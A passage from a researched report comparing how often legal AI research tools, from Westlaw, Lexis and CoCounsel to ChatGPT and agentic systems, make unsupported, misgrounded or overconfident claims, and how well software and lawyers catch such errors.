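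This measure leaves out a large group of claims that may or may not be harmless. When GPT-5 with BM25 answered the GDPR questions, about half of its claims matched the reference answers and only 1.5% had no support. Another 47.5% did not match the reference answer but had support in a relevant passage. Das and colleagues class these as incorrect. Some must be accurate extra detail, since GPT-5 wrote long answers, but others may report a real rule that does not answer the question. For example, a memo on the Montreal Convention might correctly summarise how bankruptcy pauses ordinary lawsuits. That summary would have a source but could still lead the reader to the wrong conclusion.

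The study also reports a stricter measure, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence. On this measure, between 5.3% and 27.9% of answers had a problem. These figures can't be taken as the share of really serious errors. Contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones, yet for several systems the stricter rate is higher than the ordinary one. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%.

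The checking software is a likely cause. In their benchmark paper, Das and colleagues compared the software's labels with a legal expert's. On the GDPR, it found one of the seven claims the expert had marked as contradictions and raised nearly 40 false alarms. On the civil code, it found 8 of 24 contradictions. It was much better at recognising supported claims, so the ordinary measure deserves more trust than the strict one. The same weakness matters for any product that uses one model to check another, because lawyers would most want it to catch claims that contradict the source.

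To check the results, the researchers tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by another legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. The share of answers with unsupported claims now ranged from 4.2% to 42.3%. Llama again did worst, but the best system changed to GPT-4 with embeddings, which had unsupported claims in 4.2% of GDPR answers and 8.5% of civil-code answers. Das and colleagues stress that the broad pattern carried over. For someone choosing a tool, the change in which system did best is at least as important, since the error rate of GPT-5 with BM25 rose about fourfold, from 8.3% on the original civil-code questions to 33.8% on the new ones.

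### From errors per claim to errors per answer

An error rate of 1.5% per claim sounds low, but a legal answer contains many claims. If each claim has a chance c of being unsupported and an answer has m claims, then the chance that a single claim is fine is 1 − c. The chance that all of them are fine is (1 − c) multiplied by itself m times. So

chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − c)^m.

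GPT-5 with BM25 averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR. With c = 0.015, the formula gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. The observed figure was 20.1%. The table compares the calculated and observed figures for this combination and three others.

| System | Questions | Unsupported claims (c) | Claims per answer (m) | Flawed answers, predicted | Flawed answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
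| GPT-5 with BM25 | Civil code | 1.2% | 7.5 | 9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | GDPR | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |
| Llama with embeddings | GDPR | 9.5% | 9.2 | 60% | 48.3% |
| Llama with BM25 | Civil code | 17.9% | 6.1 | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one bad claim in an answer does not make another more likely. Often it does, because several claims can go wrong together if the search misses the right article or the model misreads a passage. The bad claims are then concentrated in fewer answers, so the formula predicts too many flawed ones. The clearest example is Llama with BM25, where 91 of the 168 answers on the civil code had no unsupported claim, 33 had one and 44 had two or more. Differences in answer length lower the observed rate of flawed answers a little further, because a few very long answers contain many of the claims.

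Longer answers are more likely to contain a flaw, as the two GPT-5 rows show. The error rate per claim was nearly the same for both bodies of law, but more than twice as many GDPR answers had a flaw, mostly because they were more than twice as long. At 1.5% per claim, the formula gives about a 7% chance of at least one flaw in an answer of five claims and 45% in a memo of forty. A lawyer who asks for a short answer and then follows up will have fewer claims to check than one who asks for a full memo, though the short answer may leave out something important.

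### When the question contains a mistake

If a lawyer asked a search tool for cases supporting Schwartz's argument, it would search for passages similar to the request, which could include opinions in which a court rejected the argument. The model would then have to distinguish the passages that contradict the argument from those that support it.

Das and colleagues tested the systems with questions that contain a false premise. One question was how the GDPR makes companies submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. Many of the systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it. GPT-5 with BM25 made no unsupported claims on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but that is too few to support a firm conclusion.

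The expert's questions included many more false-premise questions, and the results were less reassuring. With BM25, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code. The best system, GPT-4 with embeddings, had rates of 11.5% and 6.5%, and the worst rate on each body of law was about 54%. All six systems did worse on these questions than on ordinary research questions for the GDPR, and four of the six did for the civil code. A system can make an unsupported claim without accepting the false premise, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often systems accepted one.

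On the civil code, Llama with BM25 made unsupported claims in 80% of answers to questions framed for ordinary citizens and 26% of answers to questions framed for legal experts. Das and colleagues suggest that precise questions leave less room for unsupported inferences. But when GPT-5 wrote the answers, the rate was higher for expert questions (11.7%) than for citizen questions (2.9%). The two sets of questions also differed in substance, so the comparison can't show that expert phrasing makes an answer safer.

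### When the tool searches in several steps

Newer tools often search more than once. An agent might look up the treaty's text, search for cases that interpret it, open the most promising ones, and search again for later decisions. In May 2026 Thomson Reuters was rebuilding CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's toolkit for agents so that it could plan and choose tools in this way, as LawSites reported. Repeated searching can help the tool recover from a bad first search, but it can also carry an early mistake into later searches. If the agent wrongly treats a Florida ruling as binding on the court in Manhattan, its next searches may all look for cases that agree with that ruling.

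*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined such mistakes in Chinese law by giving 3,414 tasks to 18 combinations of models and ways of organising the search. Most of these agents could use the same 14 tools, including statute search, case search and a tool that returns the exact text of an article. Web search was a fallback for when the legal sources returned nothing. A judge model checked the whole record of each run, including the intermediate steps, for 27 kinds of error.

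Some of these errors concern the law itself, such as citing a statute that does not exist, naming the wrong court, or letting a local regulation override a national statute. Others arise during the search. An agent may use a statute search to look for cases, read only the first of five statutes returned, or rely on a summary when the full text is available.

The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple loop of thinking, searching and reading, still made at least one error in 89% of its runs. This figure is not a general error rate for legal answers, because a single error of any of 27 kinds was enough to count a run, and the test's fixed-answer questions were limited to those that six other models had failed on every one of four attempts.

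On average, 68% of the runs in which the agents answered correctly contained a legal error, and 37% contained an error in the search process. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound, and a lawyer who copies that reasoning into a brief also copies any errors in it.

The 68% figure may be too high, though. Human experts agreed with the judge model on 86.9% of the decisions they reviewed, and small mistakes in judging add up just as small mistakes in answering do. If the judge wrongly flagged only 2% of its checks, a run checked for all 27 kinds of error would have a 42% chance of at least one false flag.

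The errors also tended to occur together. Agents that confused the rank of legal sources also mixed up competing legal doctrines about seven times as often as expected by chance. Those that got a deadline wrong were nearly three times as likely to get the route of appeal wrong. A lawyer who finds one error in an answer therefore has reason to check the rest more closely.

LawThinker, one of the ways of organising the search, has a separate checking stage, which seems to help some models search more carefully but did not make their statements about the law more accurate. With GPT-5.4, the share of runs with a process error fell from 60% under the simple loop to 46% under LawThinker. It barely changed with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 82% to 93% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Around 90% of GPT-5.4's runs contained errors about the law under either method.

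Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese law relies more on statutes than American law does, and that their test does not cover the problems of binding and persuasive precedent that American lawyers face. The test therefore does not measure how often American legal agents make errors of this kind.

### What connectors give a general assistant

Connectors let ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do some of this searching in a legal collection. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. Coverage is growing fast. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra for Law in September 2026 with 26 plugins from legal vendors, although its announcement named only four.

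The free connector to CourtListener reached ChatGPT on the same day. It covers court opinions, federal case filings and recordings of oral arguments, and every result links to the underlying document (Dahlberg, 2026, *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*). An assistant can search CourtListener by keyword or meaning. Someone asking about the Montreal Convention could use the connector to have Claude find *Fishman*, open the opinion and list the later cases that cite it. Schwartz could have used it to check all his citations without charge.

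The collection has gaps, however. CourtListener's historical cases come from books that Harvard's law library scanned, and those scans end in 2018. For later years, Free Law Project collects opinions from courts' websites and is now scanning the printed volumes as well. *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026) reports that the project had scanned more than 200,000 pages by April 2026 and was aiming for 2.5 million by the fall. A search that finds nothing in CourtListener is therefore weaker evidence that no case exists than it would be in a complete collection. The database also lacks the text of federal regulations, according to *CourtListener MCP Server*, by the legal AI vendor Vaquill AI.

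New decisions can reach a live database quickly, so a connector largely solves the problem of a model trained before they were issued. It helps less with old decisions that are no longer good law. *Roe v. Wade* passes a citation check because the case is real, even though the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. CourtListener shows which opinions cite which, but it doesn't flag cases that a later court overruled. Vaquill AI's *Is CourtListener Reliable?* gives the example of *Chevron*, a leading case on the powers of federal agencies. The user has to read *Loper Bright* to learn that the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in that decision.

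An assistant could work out whether a case is still good law by reading the cases that cite it, but a leading case may have thousands of them. Good citators are expensive, according to *Building a Citator with AI* (Gao, 2025), because American courts issue thousands of decisions a day and publishers pay lawyers to read them and record how each one treats earlier cases. Free Law Project hopes that language models can do most of this reading. Until its citator is ready, a lawyer who uses the free connector needs another way to check that a case is still good law.

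With Thomson Reuters' connector, Claude passes the whole request to CoCounsel instead of searching Westlaw itself. CoCounsel does the research and sends back an answer with links to Westlaw, according to the company's *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector*. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer said that the connector does not provide "standalone access" to the underlying content, Quartz (2026) reported. The lawyer therefore gets research that draws on KeyCite, but needs a CoCounsel subscription and has to wait several minutes for a short report, or ten or more for a long one.

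With this set-up, a lawyer can also use Claude alone without realising it. Thomson Reuters tells users to mention CoCounsel by name in their requests. A lawyer who forgets may get an answer from Claude's training or from the web, in the same window and style. Similarly, a contract attached with Claude's own upload button stays with Claude and never reaches CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters still describes the connector as a pilot that it may withdraw without notice.

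Even when a connector works, the assistant can combine the connector's results with other material. When Bob Ambrogi of LawSites asked Claude about the lawsuit between Thomson Reuters and Ross, the answer drew on both CourtListener and other websites. That was fine for a quick overview, but a lawyer writing a memo would need to know which source each sentence came from.

In May 2026, LexisNexis objected to connectors mainly because a model can add its own material to what the database returns. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes a comparison of general models alone, the same models with a Lexis connector, and Lexis+ with Protégé. LexisNexis will not approve a connector if the model adds statutes, citations or interpretations that the company did not supply, or if users could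 mistake the whole answer for Lexis content. It also wants the same question to get a consistent answer each time. LexisNexis published no figures, and it has a commercial reason to keep lawyers inside its own product. But the worry is reasonable, because Das and colleagues found models adding material that was not in their sources in every system they tested.

Lexis subscribers can still get answers based on the open web. In August 2025 LexisNexis added a switch between a legal mode, which draws on Lexis content and checks citations with Shepard's, and a general mode, which draws on the open web, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025). In a later version, users can base answers on Lexis content, the web, their own files or a mix. LexisNexis labels the sources, and a lawyer who includes the web has to read the labels to tell which material is law and which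 comes from blog posts.

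## Which kind of tool makes fewer mistakes in tests?

In a 2024 test, legal research tools made fewer mistakes than a general model answering without looking anything up. GPT-4 gave false or misgrounded answers to about 43% of the questions, compared with 17% for the best legal product. By 2025, ChatGPT with web search was as accurate as three legal tools, although it cited weaker sources. Tests published in 2026 cover some newer products, but none compares the current versions of CoCounsel, Protégé, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same questions.

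### The Stanford test of 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 on 202 legal questions. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions with an outside body before running them, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

Eighty of the questions were general, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on a particular court or date, such as whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate an employee's trouble commuting. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

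People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first checked whether it was correct. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but a correct answer to only part of the question still passed. They then checked the sources of the correct answers. For example, an answer that correctly said the Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cited nothing.

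An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and grounded, as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and gave 85% of them the same grade.

| Legal product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
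| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on about 43% of the questions. The researchers used an April 2024 version without search, so it could not look anything up, and instructed it to cite cases and avoid hedging. Those instructions made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal products, but they may also have made it less likely to answer "I don't know".

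With only 202 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. The usual margin of error for a share p of n questions is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The margin of error for Lexis+ AI is about 5 percentage points either way. The range is roughly 27% to 40% for Westlaw and 36% to 50% for GPT-4. The test therefore gives strong evidence that Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than GPT-4, and weaker evidence that Westlaw did too.

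Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. It searched only Thomson Reuters' practice guides, which do not cover much of what the researchers asked. When incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues concluded that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

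Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain errors. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained at least one error. By this rough calculation, length could explain about half of the gap between the two products.

The two products also failed for different reasons. In 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, the search missed the most relevant sources. For Westlaw that figure was 20%, but 61% of its hallucinated answers involved a reasoning error. Westlaw often found useful documents but misstated their contents, for example by reporting a defendant's argument as the court's ruling.

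These errors can be hard to spot. One wrong answer from Lexis+ AI was that police may search a car without a warrant when a driver fails to produce identification. The answer relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. Both cases are real and deal with this kind of search, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who checked only *Lopez* in a citator would probably have seen no warning, because *Lopez* itself was good law.

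Westlaw sometimes made this kind of error harder to find by stating rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. The researchers suspect that the product generated its text first, then added citations, leaving out any case that KeyCite had marked with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed only the citation.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described similar problems with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. Their answers to questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity sounded reasonable, but often misdescribed the cases they cited.

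### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw product several times and that Thomson Reuters had refused, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports.

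Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, and they ran the same questions on it in late May. The company was partly right, since the product gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave about twice as many hallucinated ones.

The company then said its own tests had found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with the researchers' 42%. The two figures may measure different things. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether searching a legal database had eliminated hallucinations, as vendors claimed. They were not estimating how often the tools fail in everyday use, and only the vendors know what their customers usually ask.

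Stricter grading of incomplete answers cannot explain the whole difference. Even if every incomplete Westlaw answer had counted as accurate, its accuracy rate would have reached only 67%. The rest must come from the questions, other differences in grading, or mistakes in one of the tests. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its test data.

LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that it had not been in contact with the researchers before the study and that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate. The company still used the first version of the study in its marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* highlighted that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI had access to cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI could search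 only practice guides.

Both companies have since replaced the products in the study. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the April 2024 tests and launched Protégé in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution in applying the results to current tools. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 several times, so the same caution applies to its results.

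### Lexis+ AI against four general assistants

Munir, Abbasi and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI again between December 2024 and April 2025. They put 50 questions to it and four general tools and sorted the answers into similar groups. Their study, *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations*, appeared in the journal of the International Association of Law Libraries.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
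|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

Lexis+ AI hallucinated least, on 20% of the 50 questions, and Copilot hallucinated on three more questions. The margin of error on Lexis+ AI's rate is about 11 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably show which of the two hallucinates less. The difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and Copilot, both general tools, was larger than the difference between Copilot and Lexis+ AI.

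### ChatGPT with web search against three legal tools

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a larger comparison that tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about American law. Large law firms, including Paul Hastings and Reed Smith, wrote the questions and model answers to reflect everyday work in private practice. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

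The tests ran during the first three weeks of July 2025. Vals AI used ChatGPT Team, a version sold to workplaces, which searched the web by default. Vals AI did not name the underlying model. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others, so the result applies to an older assistant.

Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions. They had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

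Accuracy made up half of the score. Authoritativeness, meaning the quality of the cited sources, made up 40%. The remaining 10% depended on whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client without editing it.

ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal products, which ranged from 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to Alexi's press release on the results. ChatGPT beat the legal products' average accuracy on five of the ten question types and matched it on one.

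On average, the legal products scored 6 percentage points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness. Graders awarded up to three points per question for sources, so the gap was just under a fifth of a point. Full marks generally required the authorities in the model answer. An answer lost a point if it relied on weaker ones, such as a lower court's decision when a higher court had ruled on the same matter. A lawyer using ChatGPT would therefore have had to do somewhat more work to find authorities fit for a brief.

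ChatGPT's sources scored higher only on questions that asked for the most recent information. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The study's model answer listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, but Colorado's law lapsed on July 1, 2025, just as testing began. ChatGPT correctly said that two states had such laws in force, though it cited an article instead of the statutes. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado.

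ChatGPT's web search did not help on another question, about the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions. The government publishes these limits in the Federal Register. The legal products gave the right answer, while ChatGPT told the user to check the Federal Election Commission's website.

The tools also differed when they could not find a source. Eight of ChatGPT's responses included a warning about this but still gave an answer based on its training data, which sometimes received partial marks. Midpage also failed to find suitable documents eight times, and gave no answer to three more questions because of technical faults. An answer based on training data may help a lawyer who notices the warning, but it brings back the risk of invented law that a search should reduce.

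The lawyers often lost marks because their answers were short and left out details in the model answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations, for example, they gave the basic rule without properly explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. Their lower score does not show that they made more serious mistakes, because they received fewer zeros than the AI products overall, and a zero for accuracy meant a wrong or missing answer. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that lawyers would probably have done much better with a strong incentive to spend time on each question and a partner sending weak answers back.

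The lawyers did best where a question depended on knowing the business. One question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered it as a question about real estate.

Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype* describes another test, which compared two legal products, GC AI and Oliver, with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Google's NotebookLM. The general tools could match the legal products on accuracy, but the legal products scored higher when the scoring also included usefulness.

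### Fifty-state surveys

Lawyers often need to know how every state handles the same issue, and both large publishers sell AI tools for this. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey function of Protégé in Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling.

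| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Share of existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best general model with ordinary document search, from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Westlaw produced too many false positives. On the food-stamp question, it wrongly reported that 20 states could make these deductions, sometimes because it had misread a child support law. Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and missed about seven in ten of the laws it should have found. A lawyer could correct Westlaw's survey by reading the statutes it cites, but would have no citation to check for a law that Lexis+ AI missed.

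The test did not include a general assistant. The general model's score in the table comes from an earlier study, where the model used a search system for state statutes. This is different from asking ChatGPT to search the web, but the score suggests that neither publisher's survey tool had an advantage over a fairly simple system built on a general model.

Several of the researchers had also helped to build a competing research tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes, they found that 135 were laws the government lawyers had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not fully correct the commercial products' scores, so the fair comparison is with STARA's original 83%. If Westlaw also found all 135 laws, its score would rise by about 8 points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI's score might fall, since some of its "no" answers would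 turn out to be wrong.

How the products accept questions also affected the results. Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools. Lexis+ AI allowed 5,000 characters, but its answers sometimes changed depending on how many states it searched. On a sample of 24 questions, half its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer using that version would have got more accurate answers by searching a few states at a time, although the sample is too small to say how much more accurate.

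### Thomson Reuters' tests in 2026

In July 2026 Thomson Reuters compared its new model, Thomson, with leading general models on 53 legal research questions. The company's own experts wrote the questions to resemble real work. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, while the general models had unrestricted access to the web through the Brave search engine. All the models ran inside software that Thomson Reuters had built.

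Hron and Schwarz, two Thomson Reuters executives, reported that Thomson did better on both completeness and factuality. For completeness, a language model compared each answer with an expert's list of everything a good answer needed. For factuality, a language model divided the answer into claims and checked whether the cited source supported each one. Thomson Reuters says it adjusted both measures to match its experts' scores.

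Thomson was both a different model and the only one with access to Westlaw, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the better answers. For factuality, access to Westlaw probably mattered more than the model, since the original Qwen did slightly better than Thomson when both had the same research tools. Thomson's lead might have shrunk or disappeared if the leading general models had also been able to search Westlaw.

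A claim also scores well on factuality if it matches its source, even if the source is out of date or comes from the wrong state. Using language models as graders is risky too, since checking software in other legal tests has missed many claims that contradicted their sources. Thomson Reuters chose the questions, built the software, designed the scoring and had a new product to sell. The result is reasonable evidence that access to good legal sources helps, but weak evidence that CoCounsel makes fewer errors than ChatGPT or Claude. The test did not include any of those products as a lawyer would use them.

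A second test, in August, did use CoCounsel Legal. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes 50 assignments that would each take a lawyer about six hours. In one, a client has just received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defences. CoCounsel finished each assignment in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the expert-written model answer on nearly 40% of them.

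This is an impressive result for long and realistic work. But the article does not report how many of the 50 answers contained a serious error, and an answer can be better than the model answer overall and still cite a case for a point the case does not support. Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability at Thomson Reuters, calls such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. The article also argues that realistic tests change the ranking of legal AI systems, but it gives no scores for other systems.

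OpenAI's test of Astra for Law is also a vendor's test of its own product, but it gives a clearer sign that legal sources and instructions help, because it used the same model with and without them. Even with them, the model failed nearly half of the questions.

### Why the results disagree

Web search is probably one reason ChatGPT did much better in 2025 than GPT-4 had in 2024. In the Stanford test, GPT-4 could not look anything up, while ChatGPT in the Vals test could find statutes and opinions online. The models had also improved, so the two studies cannot show how much of the change came from search. The 2025 result may not apply to a lawyer who uses a current assistant with search turned off.

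The questions also differed in difficulty. More than a third of the Stanford questions depended on a particular court or a change in the law, and about a tenth contained a false premise. The Vals questions covered more routine work, and many included instructions on where to look, such as in California's statutes. Only 14 involved more than one jurisdiction. The AI products and the lawyers generally did much worse on those 14, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

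Vals AI and the Stanford researchers also meant different things by accuracy. Vals AI gave each answer zero to three points for accuracy and averaged the scores. A tool that got full marks on 160 of 200 questions and zero on the other 40 would score 80%. So would a tool that got full marks on 80 questions and two points on the other 120. The first tool would be wrong or silent on a fifth of the questions, while the second would always reach the right conclusion, though up to 60% of its answers would contain a small mistake or omission.

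Under the Stanford rules, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any false statement, so the second tool could have a hallucination rate as high as 60%. An answer that only left something out would lose marks in the Vals AI test but still pass in the Stanford one. ChatGPT's 80% in one test therefore cannot be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65% in the other.

The results also depend on which products were tested. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted into the Vals study, and the legal publisher vLex withdrew its Vincent AI before publication, according to the LawSites report quoted in Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, which makes poor results less likely to appear. It also disclosed that at least one company it tested was a customer.

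Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that CoCounsel and Vincent AI had both taken part in Vals AI's February 2025 report on other tasks, such as summarising documents. The absences were therefore not due to a general refusal to work with Vals AI. But they mean that the study's finding that legal tools and ChatGPT were equally accurate applies to three smaller products, and may not hold for the two that most American lawyers know best.

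Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Lexis+ AI are hard for independent researchers to test. Westlaw's tool was at first available only to law firms, and LexisNexis's terms of service did not allow software to submit questions. Magesh and colleagues had to paste each question into the legal products by hand and check long answers against the cited cases. By the time their study appeared in a journal in April 2025, LexisNexis had replaced the version of Lexis+ AI they had tested.

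## Which errors get past the lawyer?

The errors most likely to get past a lawyer are citing a real case for a point it doesn't support and leaving out a relevant authority. A database lookup exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point, and research the question again to find a missing authority. Tools that search a legal database invent fewer cases than a chatbot that doesn't search one, so a larger share of their errors probably needs this slower checking.

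### Why some errors are easier to catch

As Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence*, most drafting errors are in text that a lawyer can compare with the record. An omission leaves no text to check, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, cites a judge in the state who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling appellate decisions.

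Some errors on the page also take more work to catch than others. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case exists and the citation is correct, but the sentence isn't in the opinion. It fits the principles that the *Zubulake* rulings discuss, so a lawyer who knows those rulings could easily miss the error.

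A text search would have caught this error. It works best on a few distinctive words, since brackets and ellipses can break up a longer quotation. Finding the words doesn't show that the court adopted them, though, because they could come from a dissent or from the court's summary of one side's argument.

A text search is little help when the filing paraphrases a case. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the defamatory statement. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that the case is real but contains nothing about identifying the speaker's words, an error that only someone who read the opinion would notice. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* found misleading summaries harder to detect than bad citations.

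A confident tone doesn't show that an answer is right either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict, a supporting authority and a confidence score out of ten. Meta AI was wrong while scoring its confidence at nine or ten in 19 scenarios, Perplexity in 9 and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 4. All three did worst on ten scenarios about modern changes in the law, including a 2018 amendment on when courts must enforce a contract. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have made them sound surer than usual, though lawyers often ask for definite answers too.

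### How well software finds the same errors

Tests of citation-checking software show a similar order of difficulty. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs and added 300 descriptions of case holdings written by language models. They had GPT-5 check the citations as an agent that could search legal sources. It reliably flagged cases that did not exist and citations whose case name did not match. It caught 95.2% of false quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. It caught fewer of the errors in misstated content (83.2%) and page numbers (52.8%).

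Page numbers were hard partly because free legal databases often lack them. A lawyer without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription has the same difficulty.

The agent also raised many false alarms. It caught 84.4% of the planted errors overall, but its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of its warnings that were right, was only 55.0%, so about four warnings in ten were right. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. A careful lawyer's brief should have a much lower error rate, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

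Verma tested whether a model can tell when a real case doesn't support a sentence. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and changed either the case or only the page number. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the paragraph. The table shows results for four of the fourteen set-ups on court opinions.

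| Model | Unrelated case: errors caught | Another case from the same opinion: errors caught | Wrong page of the right case: errors caught | False alarms on correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

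When the models accepted a wrong page, they tended to do so because it discussed the right subject. A tired lawyer skimming the page could make the same mistake. Some wrong page numbers are harmless slips, but the test also resembles the more serious problem of misgrounded answers.

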